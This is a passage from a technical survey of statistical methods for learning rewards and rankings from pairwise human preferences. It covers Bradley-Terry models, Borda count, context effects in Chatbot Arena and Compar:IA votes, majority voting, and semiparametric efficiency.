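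For Bradley-Terry scores, the remedy is to change the filling of the sandwich covariance $J^{-1}KJ^{-1}$. In place of squaring the gradient of each judgment separately, the analyst first adds up the gradients for each annotator:

$$K_{\text{cluster}}=\frac1N\sum_a G_aG_a^\top,\qquad G_a=\sum_{t\ \text{by}\ a}\nabla\ell_t .$$

The cross-products inside $G_aG_a^\top$ account for the correlation between an annotator's judgments, including judgments of different pairs. The approximation relies on having many annotators, none of whom supplies a large share of the data. With 25 annotators, the sum of these matrices has rank at most 24 because the gradients sum to zero at the estimate, so it cannot describe the uncertainty in hundreds of parameters.

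Correlated votes affect Chatbot Arena much less, because its 240,000 votes come from 90,000 users. If everyone voted equally often, a correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same user would raise the variance by only about 8%, though a few very active users could raise it further. Clustering corrects the standard error but does not change the estimate, so an interval around a Borda-type score still does not cover the mean reward.

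### Borda count as an aggregation rule

Whether that is a fault depends on whether the mean reward is the better target. Shirali and colleagues argue for the mean because choices determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant. Under weak conditions, a weighted sum is then the only way to combine the types' rewards that gives a ranking independent of those constants. They take equal weights as the natural choice, but say that how to aggregate is a social and policy question.

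The mean reward also has a weakness. The logistic curve measures reward in units of judgment noise, so an annotator who chooses more consistently appears to have larger rewards and gets more weight in the mean, whether or not they care more. The Borda count limits each annotator's influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when annotators make no errors and sampling is uniform, an option's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's rankings of all the options. They add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

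A scoring rule gives an option points according to its place in each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is the only scoring rule, up to rescaling, that can be computed from pair probabilities. Suppose one voter ranks three options b-a-c and another c-a-b. Every pair is tied, and the same is true if the voters rank them a-b-c and c-b-a. Counting first places gives different results in the two cases, so it can't be computed from pair probabilities. Some rules based on majority contests also need only pair probabilities, but they are not scoring rules. If each option's utility varies around its mean independently and in the same way, then under mild conditions Borda count ranks the options by mean utility.

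Siththaranjan and colleagues mainly object that the Borda count can fail to reflect how much is at stake. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Information about the grants gets a low Borda count, although it matters enormously to the students who need it. The Borda count can also rank one option below another that has lower mean utility and loses to it in a majority vote. In another of their examples, option a has the highest mean utility and beats both b and c with probability 0.6, but b beats c with probability 0.9, so b's Borda count is 0.60 and a's is 0.57. Annotators who know that answers are ranked this way have an incentive to misreport, for instance by marking a close rival to their favorite below answers they like less.

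The dependence on $D$ is harder to defend than any of this. In an election, the candidates are fixed before anyone votes and each counts once, but in preference learning the alternatives are whatever the language model wrote. An answer's score therefore rises if the model often writes weak answers that lose to it. A developer could deliberately choose the distribution of alternatives and defend the resulting Borda order. However, the theorem guarantees only the order, and a policy trained on the reward also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

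## Preferences that depend on context

Pooling judgments from people who disagree can break the Bradley-Terry model, and so can pooling judgments made in different circumstances. A preference depends on context if the probability of choosing one option over another changes with something other than the separate merits of the two. Four kinds of context matter for preference learning:

- the other option in the pair, which may change the features a judge attends to;
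- the menu, meaning any further options on offer;
- the presentation, such as the order, length and formatting of the answers;
- circumstances that the model does not take as input, such as the topic, the judge's hurry or the judge's identity.

Some kinds of context dependence leave the Bradley-Terry model correct and change only what its scores mean. Others make the model misspecified, so the fitted scores depend on which contexts the developer sampled.

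### Luce's choice axiom and Debreu's recordings

Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that adding or removing options should not disturb the relative odds of the others. Write $P(a,M)$ for the probability of choosing $a$ from the menu $M$. Luce's choice axiom requires, for every smaller menu $M'$ that contains $a$,

$$P(a,M)=P(a,M')\sum_{b\in M'}P(b,M).$$

If every option has some chance of being chosen, each option $a$ then has a single score $s_a$, and $P(a,M)$ is proportional to $e^{s_a}$. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

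Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that the axiom is vacuous when all the data come from two-option menus. Such data can only test the product rule,

$$p_{12}\,p_{23}\,p_{31}=p_{21}\,p_{32}\,p_{13},$$

which is the condition $k=0$ from earlier sections with the logarithms removed. Votes on pairs of answers can therefore refute the Bradley-Terry model, but they can't show whether a third answer would change the odds between the first two.

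Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960. His example is now usually told with a red bus and a blue bus, but Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, notes that the original used recordings of a Debussy quartet, a Beethoven symphony and the same symphony under another conductor. Suppose a listener offered any two of these recordings is equally likely to choose either. Luce's axiom then implies that each gets a third of the choices when all three are offered, so the Beethoven share rises from a half to two thirds just because a second version is available. More plausibly, the quartet keeps its half and the two versions of the symphony split the rest.

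All the pair probabilities in that example are one half, so the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly. But if one Beethoven recording has slightly better sound, the listener may usually choose it over the other and still choose evenly between each of them and the quartet. The product rule then fails, as it did for the corrected answer in the section on intransitive preferences.

### Why near-copies are easier to tell apart

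The usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry model gives each option an independent error. Suppose instead that a judge perceives the utilities $U_i=s_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors are jointly normal with common variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is $\rho_{ij}$. The perceived difference $U_i-U_j$ has mean $s_i-s_j$ and variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho_{ij})$, so

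$$p_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho_{ij})}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If two answers share most of their features, whatever the judge happens to like or dislike that day affects both about equally and cancels out. Less noise remains in the comparison, and the same difference in scores produces a more lopsided vote. Relative to pairs with correlation $\rho_0$, the score gap counts as if it were multiplied by

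$$\kappa_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho_{ij}}}.$$

The logistic version of this is $\lambda_{ij}=\kappa_{ij}(s_i-s_j)$, where $\lambda_{ij}$ is again the log-odds. If the multiplier is $\kappa\neq 1$ between two near-copies and 1 between each of them and an unrelated third option, the cycle sum is $(\kappa-1)$ times the score gap between the near-copies. No single set of scores then fits all three pairs unless the near-copies are equally good.

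### Related models in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a good place to look for this effect because language models come in families of near-copies. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then used maximum likelihood to jointly estimate the scores and a multiplier for each kind of relation, with the multiplier for unrelated pairs fixed at 1.

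The main analysis drops ties and keeps the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 remaining votes, which total 1.14 million votes. The replication uses a separate release of about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models from 2025, with the same 50-vote cutoff. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets, and those for the main analysis come from resampling whole model families.

| Relation | Pairs (main) | Multiplier, ties dropped | Ties modelled | Ties as half wins | Replication, ties dropped |
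|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. If the errors of unrelated models are uncorrelated, this multiplier corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between the errors of different versions.

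Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The standard error of the direct figure is about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Bakshi and colleagues regressed the direct log-odds on those implied by shared opponents across all pairs. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, close to the 1 that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 for the three kinds of relatives.

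Ties are the most obvious threat to this result. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, against 35% between unrelated models. Dropping ties discards a larger share of the votes between related models, and perhaps the least certain ones. In the "ties modelled" column, ties have their own probability for each kind of relation, so related models can tie more often and still have more lopsided results when they don't tie. Counting each tie as half a win, as the Arena leaderboard does, moves the odds between related models closer to even. All the multipliers stay above 1, but the size of the version effect depends on how the analyst treats ties.

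Launch timing doesn't seem to explain the effect. Arena shows new models more often, so pooled scores could mix periods with different voters and opponents. When each model has a separate score for each week, the multipliers are 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13, and the multiplier for unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other is 0.99.

The replication provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Two of its three intervals include 1 or touch it, although a joint test on a slightly larger set of pairs rejects the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.004). In the 2025 data, similarity of wording predicts lopsided votes so well that adding the family labels barely improves the prediction, but the labels still help in a 2024 release that includes the answers' text. In both datasets, similarity of wording and formatting predicts the effect better than similarity of meaning.

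### How much the multipliers matter

Adding the multipliers, along with separate tie terms, leaves the leaderboard almost unchanged. The rank correlation with the ordinary scores is 0.9999, no model moves more than three places, and no related pair swaps order. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and a positive multiplier changes the size of a predicted lead but not its direction. The additions reduce the average loss on held-out votes by about 0.1%, and nearly all of that gain comes from modelling ties. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the multipliers from the older data unchanged to the newer release, the gain in predicting which model wins was too small to distinguish from zero.

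The effect matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues used their fitted model to simulate a number of votes on a new version, then estimated its win rate against its predecessor in three ways. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Votes on the new version | Against unrelated models, ordinary scores | Against unrelated models, known multiplier | Directly against the old version |
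|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

In the last row, about 2.5 points of the ordinary scores' error are bias, which more votes of the same kind would not reduce. With only 100 votes, the random error is larger, and using the correct multiplier makes the estimate slightly worse.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so a separate experiment tested the menu effect with four language models as judges. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two shifted the log-odds towards the answer that wasn't copied by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16), as in Debreu's example. But that figure pools choices over 200 prompts. The average shift within prompts was 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), and only two of the four judges showed a clear effect.

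Bakshi and colleagues treat the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. A reward model scores an answer to a given prompt, whereas Arena scores a language model across all prompts. Two samples from one policy are near-copies, so the argument about correlated errors could apply to them. In a data set of human judgments on summaries, such pairs had a multiplier of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24). However, the multiplier was only 1.02 when fitted separately to the training part of the data, and among pairs of model-written summaries, more similar texts had smaller rather than larger multipliers. They call the test inconclusive.

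### Two kinds of prompt

Pooling over prompts can produce both of Debreu's effects even if every prompt obeys Luce's axiom. Suppose a language model A and its older version A′ are compared with an unrelated model B. The scores of A, A′ and B are 2, 1.5 and 0 on coding prompts and −1, −1.5 and 0 on writing prompts, and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly correct for each kind of prompt.

| Pair | Coding | Writing | Pooled equally |
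|---|---|---|---|
| A over A′ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A′ over B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| A over B | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

In the pooled column, the log-odds of A over A′ are 0.50, but the comparisons with B imply only 0.30. An analyst would therefore estimate that votes between A and A′ are more decisive than their scores imply. This happens because A and A′ are strong and weak on the same prompts, so pooling moves the comparisons with B towards even odds but doesn't change the comparison between A and A′. Pooling also produces the menu effect. If each kind of prompt follows Luce's axiom, adding A′ to a choice between A and B lowers the pooled odds of A over B from 1.35 to 1.14.

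This could be part of what happens in Arena. The multipliers did not shrink when Bakshi and colleagues let scores vary across 20 prompt topics, but the topics are coarse, and strengths may still vary within them.

If the developer records the kind of prompt, the remedy is to give each option one score per kind. The model then has four free parameters instead of two and is correct, so the efficiency theorems apply again. The cost is that only half the judgments bear on each score. If the developer doesn't record it, maximum likelihood averages over the contexts in the data. Let $Q(c)$ be the share of context $c$, and suppose the sampling plan is the same in every context. The fitted scores then converge to the pseudo-true parameter for the averaged probabilities

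$$\bar p_{ij}(Q)=\sum_c Q(c)\,p_{ij}(c),$$

so the limit moves when $Q$ does.

| Share of coding prompts | Score of A | Score of A′ | Score of B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0 | A, A′, B |
| 50% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0 | A, B, A′ |
| 25% | −0.26 | −0.71 | 0 | B, A, A′ |

Suppose the developer collects judgments on an even mix, but three quarters of users' prompts are about writing. With 10,000 judgments per pair, the standard error of A's lead over B is about 0.02. The estimated lead of 0.37 is therefore precise but has the wrong sign for the prompts users send. Maximum likelihood is still locally asymptotically minimax, but for estimating the pseudo-true parameter of the training mix rather than that of the users' mix.

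A developer who has recorded the contexts can also keep one score per option and change the target, by weighting each judgment by its context's share in use divided by its share in training. If the training prompts are an even mix of coding and other topics, and coding makes up 25% of use, the weighted data are worth roughly 80% as many unweighted judgments. If 95% of the training prompts had been about coding, they would be worth only about 9% as many. Weighting can't help with a context that never occurs in the training data.

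A reward model $r(x,y)$ takes the prompt as input, so it can in principle learn a different score for every kind of prompt. It still pools comparisons made under different conditions when those conditions are not in its input, such as the interface, how much time the judge had, or what the judge had just read.

### Order, length and formatting

The effect of presentation can belong to an answer or to its position on the screen. If bold text adds the same amount to an answer's log-odds against every opponent, the log-odds remain additive. Xing (2026) makes this point in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* about any bonus that belongs to the option. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, and its scores are merit plus bonus. No test of fit can reveal the bonus, because the model is correctly specified and the only error is in how the developer interprets the scores.

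By contrast, a bonus for the answer shown first distorts the pooled log-odds even when the developer shows each pair equally often in either order. Suppose the bonus adds 1 to the log-odds. A true gap of 1 then gives pooled log-odds of about 0.80, and a true gap of 2 gives about 1.67. The second figure is more than twice the first, so the pooled log-odds no longer add. Randomising the order removes the advantage of going first but not this distortion. Recording the order and adding a term for it to the model removes both.

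Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied how the presentation of answers relates to votes in Compar:IA, a French government arena where users compare two anonymous models. They found no position effect on average, as the first model won 49.94% of non-tied votes. They added the differences in measured features between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry log-odds. In the full analysis, with 127,092 votes on 116 models, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning for bold text, 16.8% for vocabulary variety and 8.3% for length.

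These associations vary with context. In a model with all the features, extra bold text went with 15.8% higher odds in single-turn conversations but only 3.1% in longer ones. Code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds on coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks, while the pooled estimate across all tasks was close to zero. Zilinskas and colleagues had not validated the keyword rules that assigned the task labels. About 89% of the votes came after a single turn, so the pooled scores mostly reflect first answers. A developer whose users hold long conversations would want an average that gives those conversations more weight.

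Adjusting for all the features moves 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks, a far larger change than the family multipliers make in Chatbot Arena. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better, because a longer answer may be more complete and a well-organised one easier to use, so the adjustment may remove quality along with bias. The raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capabilities covering 38 of the models, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that neither ranking is a definitive measure of quality and recommend publishing both. To separate bias from quality, researchers would have to vary the formatting of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

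Even an experiment of that kind would not show which effects the target should include. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, if different contexts bring different legitimate considerations to mind. They object to learning from variation caused by surface wording or presentation order. Their standard example is that people choose differently when they read "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". A reward model fitted to either version alone could predict judgments on that version very accurately.

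### What pairwise votes cannot identify

A developer might hope to estimate merit and context effects together from the votes. Xing shows why this fails without further assumptions, using the model

$$\lambda_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j).$$

Here $v$ is the reward the judge would assign after careful thought, $\beta_{ij}\ge0$ is how much of the difference the judge notices, and $\eta_{ij}$ is the combined effect of order, format and habit. For any rewards $v$, including the reverse of the true ones, and any multipliers $\beta_{ij}$, setting $\eta_{ij}=\lambda_{ij}-\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)$ reproduces every pair probability exactly. More votes make the estimate of $\lambda_{ij}$ more precise, but they can't identify $v$, $\beta_{ij}$ and $\eta_{ij}$ separately.

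Even with every $\eta_{ij}$ set to zero to rule out the habits, a pair's direct log-odds do not determine its gap and multiplier separately. The direct log-odds of 0.61 between the two Llama 3 models could be a gap of 0.42 with a multiplier of 1.45, or a gap of 0.61 with a multiplier of 1. Bakshi and colleagues can estimate multipliers only because they assume that all pairs with the same relation share one, and that unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1. They find that votes between near-copies are more decisive, whereas limited attention would make them less decisive, because Xing's judges overlook differences that are hard to see.

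Correlated errors raise the same difficulty. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that if utilities are jointly normal, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations give the same pair probabilities. For example, if three options have equal means, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. They also prove that choices of the best of three options determine the means and correlations, up to shifts and scaling that don't affect any choice. In Debreu's example, the quartet's share of three-way choices is close to a half if the two Beethoven recordings are near-copies, and a third if all the errors are independent and identically distributed. But these choices don't reveal where a correlation comes from, because pooling the two kinds of prompt above also produces a menu effect, even when no single judgment has correlated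 errors.

Some context effects are easy to isolate with the right experiment. Suppose annotators see the same pair in both orders, and going first adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. Half the difference between answer $i$'s log-odds in the two orders is then the position bonus. The average of the two log-odds is $\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j)$ if no other habit affects the choice. A small average could still mean that the answers are almost equally good, or that one is much better in a way most annotators miss.

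## Estimators that assume less and what they cost

When the preference model is correct, the efficiency theorems favour estimators that use all the information in the judgments. When the model is wrong, estimators that use less of it can do better. A clear example is a developer's choice between keeping every label and keeping only the majority vote when several people label the same item.

### All the labels or only the majority vote

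Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, study $n$ items with $m$ labels each. The probability that a labeler chooses label 1 depends on $\theta^\top x$, where $x$ is the item's feature vector. In preference learning, an item would be a pair of answers and $x$ the difference between their features. They compare fitting logistic regression to all $nm$ labels with fitting it to the $n$ majority votes. The direction of $\theta$ determines which answer the model predicts will win, and its length determines how confident the prediction is.

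The table shows how the results depend on $m$ when the features have a standard Gaussian distribution.

| Quantity | All labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, correct curve | order $1/m$ | order $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Variance of the direction, wrong curve or labelers with different curves | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Fitted length relative to true length, correct curve | 1 | order $\sqrt m$ |

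Majority voting loses information because the majority vote is informative only when its outcome is uncertain. When the number of labelers $m$ is large, the outcome is uncertain only for items whose probability of label 1 is within about $1/\sqrt m$ of one half, and only a fraction of about $1/\sqrt m$ of items are that close.

If the curve is wrong, the variance of the direction with all labels is proportional to

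$$\mathbb E[e(Z)^2]+\frac1m\,\mathbb E[v(Z)].$$

Here $Z$ is the component of $x$ along the true direction, $e(Z)$ is the gap between the fitted probability and the labelers' average probability, and $v(Z)$ is the variance of a label. More labels per item average out the label noise but don't change $e(Z)$. The first term, like the $(p-q)^2$ term in the sandwich covariance, comes from the random draw of items, so only more items can reduce it.

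Majority votes avoid this floor because the shape of the curve hardly matters. Away from the decision boundary, both the votes and the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, and close to the boundary, every smooth curve is nearly a straight line.

The floor matters sooner when the curve is more wrong. If labels follow a normal curve with a coefficient vector of length 1, the best logistic fit is wrong by at most about 0.01, and the first term matches the label noise only at about 3,700 labels per item. The floor matters sooner if half of all labels are coin flips and the rest follow a logistic curve with log-odds $4Z$. In that case, the formulas give approximately the following values for $n$ times the variance of the direction, per component.

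| Labels per item | All labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 99 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Majority voting performs better from about 20 labels per item. But a developer who can choose new items should usually label those instead of collecting more labels on the same ones. Spreading the 99 labels over 99 items would lower the variance to about 0.07.

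The comparison relies on the Gaussian assumption, or at least on the component of $x$ along the true direction being independent of the rest. A wrong curve then changes only the length of the fitted vector, so both methods converge to the same direction. When the comparisons are among a few options, majority voting can change the ranking that the fit converges to, as well as the variance. In the earlier example of the corrected answer, Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all the judgments rank the options 1, 3, 2. If the developer replaces every 11 judgments on a pair with their majority vote, the probabilities for 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 1 over 3 rise from 0.9, 0.55 and 0.6 to about 1.00, 0.63 and 0.75, and the fitted ranking becomes 1, 2, 3.

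Majority voting also distorts the size of preferences. With m = 25 labels, a 60% preference becomes an 85% chance of winning the vote. The fitted rewards are too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt m$, which has the same effect on the KL-penalised policy as dividing $\beta$ by that factor. Cheng and colleagues prove that the votes don't determine the length of $\theta$ if the analyst knows neither the curve nor the number of labelers. If the analyst knows both, the smallest attainable variance for the length grows like $\sqrt m$. They also show that no method restricted to majority votes can estimate the direction with variance of smaller order than $1/\sqrt m$.

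Their experiments support using all the labels. One used 108 photographs of two similar bird species, with 39 labels each. Another used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images with about 50 labels each. The labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of those images, so using all the labels and majority voting performed almost identically on the full set. On the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, using all the labels gave lower classification error and better-calibrated predictions, as it did on the birds. It also did better when a neural network simulated the labelers. Majority voting did not do better in any of the three experiments, so the support for its robustness is theoretical.

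### Maximum-score ranking

If the goal is only a ranking, the analyst can drop the probability curve altogether. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, choose the ranking that agrees with as many judgments as possible. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times annotators preferred $i$ to $j$, the estimate maximises

$$\sum_{i\text{ ranked above }j}(c_{ij}-c_{ji}).$$

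For the corrected answer, given one judgment on each of the three pairs, the ranking 1, 2, 3 agrees with an average of 2.05 of the three judgments, and the Bradley-Terry ranking agrees with an average of 1.95.

The target is a ranking in which, for any pair of options, every rater is more likely to prefer the higher one. Raters may differ in how decisive they are, but the theorem doesn't cover opposite tastes or cyclic preferences. If raters make $N$ judgments on uniformly drawn pairs of $M$ options, the number of pairs in the wrong order is at most of order $M^3\log M/(Nq^2)$, where $q$ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of preferring the higher and the lower option of a pair. This matches the best possible rate up to the logarithmic factor.

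The simulations in the table have 500 options and 250,000 judgments, about two per pair. The last two columns give the share of pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

| How the judgments arise | Bradley-Terry | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Better option wins with probability 0.55 to 0.95, whatever the distance in rank | 3.10% | 0.49% |
| Better option wins with probability 0.75 to 0.85 within each half of the ranking, 0.65 to 0.75 across halves | 5.39% | 0.32% |
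| Bradley-Terry model | 1.75% | 3.02% |

Bradley-Terry loses for different reasons in the first two rows. In the first, the better option of every pair wins 75% of the time on average. With equal sampling, maximum likelihood would eventually find the right ranking, but it needs a great deal of data because the overall win rates of options next to each other in the ranking differ by only 0.1 percentage points. In the second, the best option in the lower half wins about 55% of its comparisons and the worst option in the upper half about 45%, so Bradley-Terry ranks these two in the wrong order however many judgments the analyst collects.

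When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the maximum-score ranking contains about 70% more errors than the ranking from the correct likelihood. Zhang and Chen call it "only slightly inferior", which seems to understate the difference. The correct likelihood has a larger advantage with rankings of three to five options, where it puts 1.20% of pairs in the wrong order, against 3.29% for maximum score.

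Finding the best ranking exactly is also computationally intractable for many options, so they use a local search. Their guarantee still holds if the ranking this search finds agrees with the judgments at least as well as the true ranking does, which happened in more than 95% of the simulations.

A ranking omits the gaps between scores, which a KL-penalised policy needs, and it requires several comparisons per option. For a reward that is linear in known features, econometricians use a related method that chooses the coefficients that predict the most judgments correctly. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, cites a proof that this method's error shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many judgments, compared with four times as many at a rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

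### An unknown link

Kallus keeps the assumption that preferences depend on a difference in rewards but lets the curve, or link, be any increasing function. If the policy class contains the best policy for a given KL budget, the pair probabilities have the form

$$p=\Psi\big(\log\rho(y_1)-\log\rho(y_0)\big),$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the policy's probability of answer $y$ divided by the reference policy's, and $\Psi$ is unknown. Econometricians call this a single-index model because everything about the prompt and answers enters through one number. DPO is the special case in which $\Psi$ is a logistic curve with a known scale.

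An unknown curve can absorb any rescaling of the rewards, so the data no longer determine their scale. The target is therefore the policy with the highest reward within a fixed KL budget, which sets the scale. The comparisons still identify the relative sizes of the gaps if they include enough triples of answers. Index differences must add along every triple, and the only increasing transformations that preserve this addition are changes of scale.

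Kallus proposes three methods. PSPO maximises the likelihood over the policy and all increasing curves together. OSPO estimates the curve for each candidate policy by regressing the judgments on that policy's index, then uses the fitted curve in the likelihood. RSPO chooses the policy whose index best separates the comparisons that $y_1$ won from those it lost, without estimating the curve.

PSPO is consistent, but the proof gives no rate. For policy classes of limited complexity, OSPO and RSPO converge at a rate of nearly $N^{-1/2}$. For one richer class, the guarantees are about $N^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $N^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, so halving the RSPO bound would take about 4,000 times as much data. These guarantees assume exact optimisation, but the experiments use gradient-based approximations.

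In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs, all the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the curve moved further from logistic, DPO got worse and OSPO did best throughout. At the largest departure, the higher-reward response was preferred only 51% of the time when the reward gap was 0.5, but 94% of the time when the gap was 2. A small experiment with a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed the same pattern, but its results were noisier. Its preferences were generated by a reward model and an artificial curve, so it isn't evidence that human preferences depart from the logistic curve by this much.

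Allowing the link to be unknown would solve the problem in the earlier example with normal errors. It doesn't account for cyclic preferences, or for near-copies that are unusually easy to tell apart, because every pair must still follow the same curve. If the policy class doesn't contain the best policy, Kallus expects each method to approach its own best approximation, and these approximations can differ.

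### Influence functions and the efficiency bound

To compare such methods by precision, we need a version of the inverse-information bound for models with an unknown curve or no parametric form at all. Let $O$ be one observation and write the target as a function $\theta(P)$ of its distribution $P$. Take any smooth path of distributions $P_\varepsilon$ that passes through $P$ at $\varepsilon=0$, and let $s(O)$ be the derivative of the log-likelihood along it. An influence function $\phi$ has mean zero and satisfies

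$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\theta(P_\varepsilon)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\mathbb E[\phi(O)\,s(O)]$$

for every path that the model allows. The error of an estimator with this influence function is approximately the average of $\phi(O)$ over the data, so its large-sample variance is $\mathbb E[\phi^2]/N$.

Along a single path the problem has one parameter, and the classical bound is $(\mathbb E[\phi s])^2/(N\,\mathbb E[s^2])$. The semiparametric efficiency bound is the largest such value over all allowed paths. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it is at most $\mathbb E[\phi^2]/N$, with equality if the model allows a path whose $s$ is proportional to $\phi$. If the model allows no such path, the bound is smaller and equals the variance of the projection of $\phi$ onto the allowed derivatives, divided by $N$.

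Suppose again that the three options are equally good and $N$ judgments are spread evenly over the pairs, and let the target be the log-odds of A over B. Let $Y$ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first option named and 0 otherwise. If any pair probabilities are possible, $\phi$ is $12(Y-\tfrac12)$ for a judgment of A against B and zero for every other judgment, which gives a variance bound of $12/N$. If only Bradley-Terry probabilities are possible, the projection is $8(Y-\tfrac12)$ for A against B and $4(Y-\tfrac12)$ for both A against C and C against B, which gives a bound of $8/N$. Direct comparison attains the first bound and Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood attains the second, so each is efficient for its own set of distributions. The two estimators converge to different numbers if the log-odds of A over C and of C over B don't sum to the log-odds of A over B.

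### Targets that don't need the Bradley-Terry model

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, choose the target first. They let the pair probabilities $p(x)$ depend on the prompt $x$ in any way and define the scores of the language models as

$$\theta=\mathbb E[F(p(X))]$$

for a known smooth function $F$. One choice of $F$ gives each model's Borda count. Another gives its average log-odds, which equals the Bradley-Terry score if that model is correct. A third uses the random walk behind rank centrality.

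The obvious estimate predicts the pair probabilities by machine learning and averages $F$ over the prompts. But its prediction errors carry over into the scores. The influence function supplies a correction:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[F(\hat p(x_i))+\sum_{j<k}\frac{S_{i,jk}}{\mu_{jk}(x_i)}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_{jk}}\,\big(Y_{i,jk}-\hat p_{jk}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $S_{i,jk}$ is 1 if annotators compared models $j$ and $k$ on prompt $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu_{jk}(x_i)$ is the probability of that comparison under the sampling plan. The correction compares actual judgments with predicted ones, giving more weight to rarely sampled pairs and to pairs that affect the target strongly. Each prediction comes from a model trained on other parts of the data.

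This estimator attains the efficiency bound for $\theta$ if every pair has a reasonable chance of selection on every prompt, selection depends only on the prompt, and the prediction errors shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$. The target must also be smooth. The derivative of log-odds with respect to the win probability $p$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$, which is 4 at an even split but about 100 when one model wins 99% of the time. Average log-odds can therefore be hard to estimate when some preferences are nearly unanimous.

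In simulations with 1,000 prompts, nominal 95% intervals for the average log-odds covered the true value 9% of the time without the correction and 90% with it. For Borda counts, the correction raised coverage from 17% to 94%. Frauen and colleagues also tested a corrected estimator that assumes the Bradley-Terry model. It was the most accurate when that model was true, as expected from its lower efficiency bound, but was less accurate than the unrestricted version when the model was false.

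Efficient estimates of different targets can disagree even with unlimited data. In the earlier example with pair probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, option 1 has the highest Borda count but option 2 has the highest average log-odds, so efficient estimators of the two targets converge on different winners. The three targets also produced somewhat different rankings on Chatbot Arena data with 20 models and about 33,000 prompts. A developer can't determine which target they should want by estimating each one more efficiently.

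Some efficiency results still assume the Bradley-Terry model. In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attain a semiparametric efficiency bound for the human score of a new model that only language models have judged. Their method allows the judges' biases to take a flexible form but assumes that human comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, the bound does not protect against the resulting bias.

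### An auxiliary preference model

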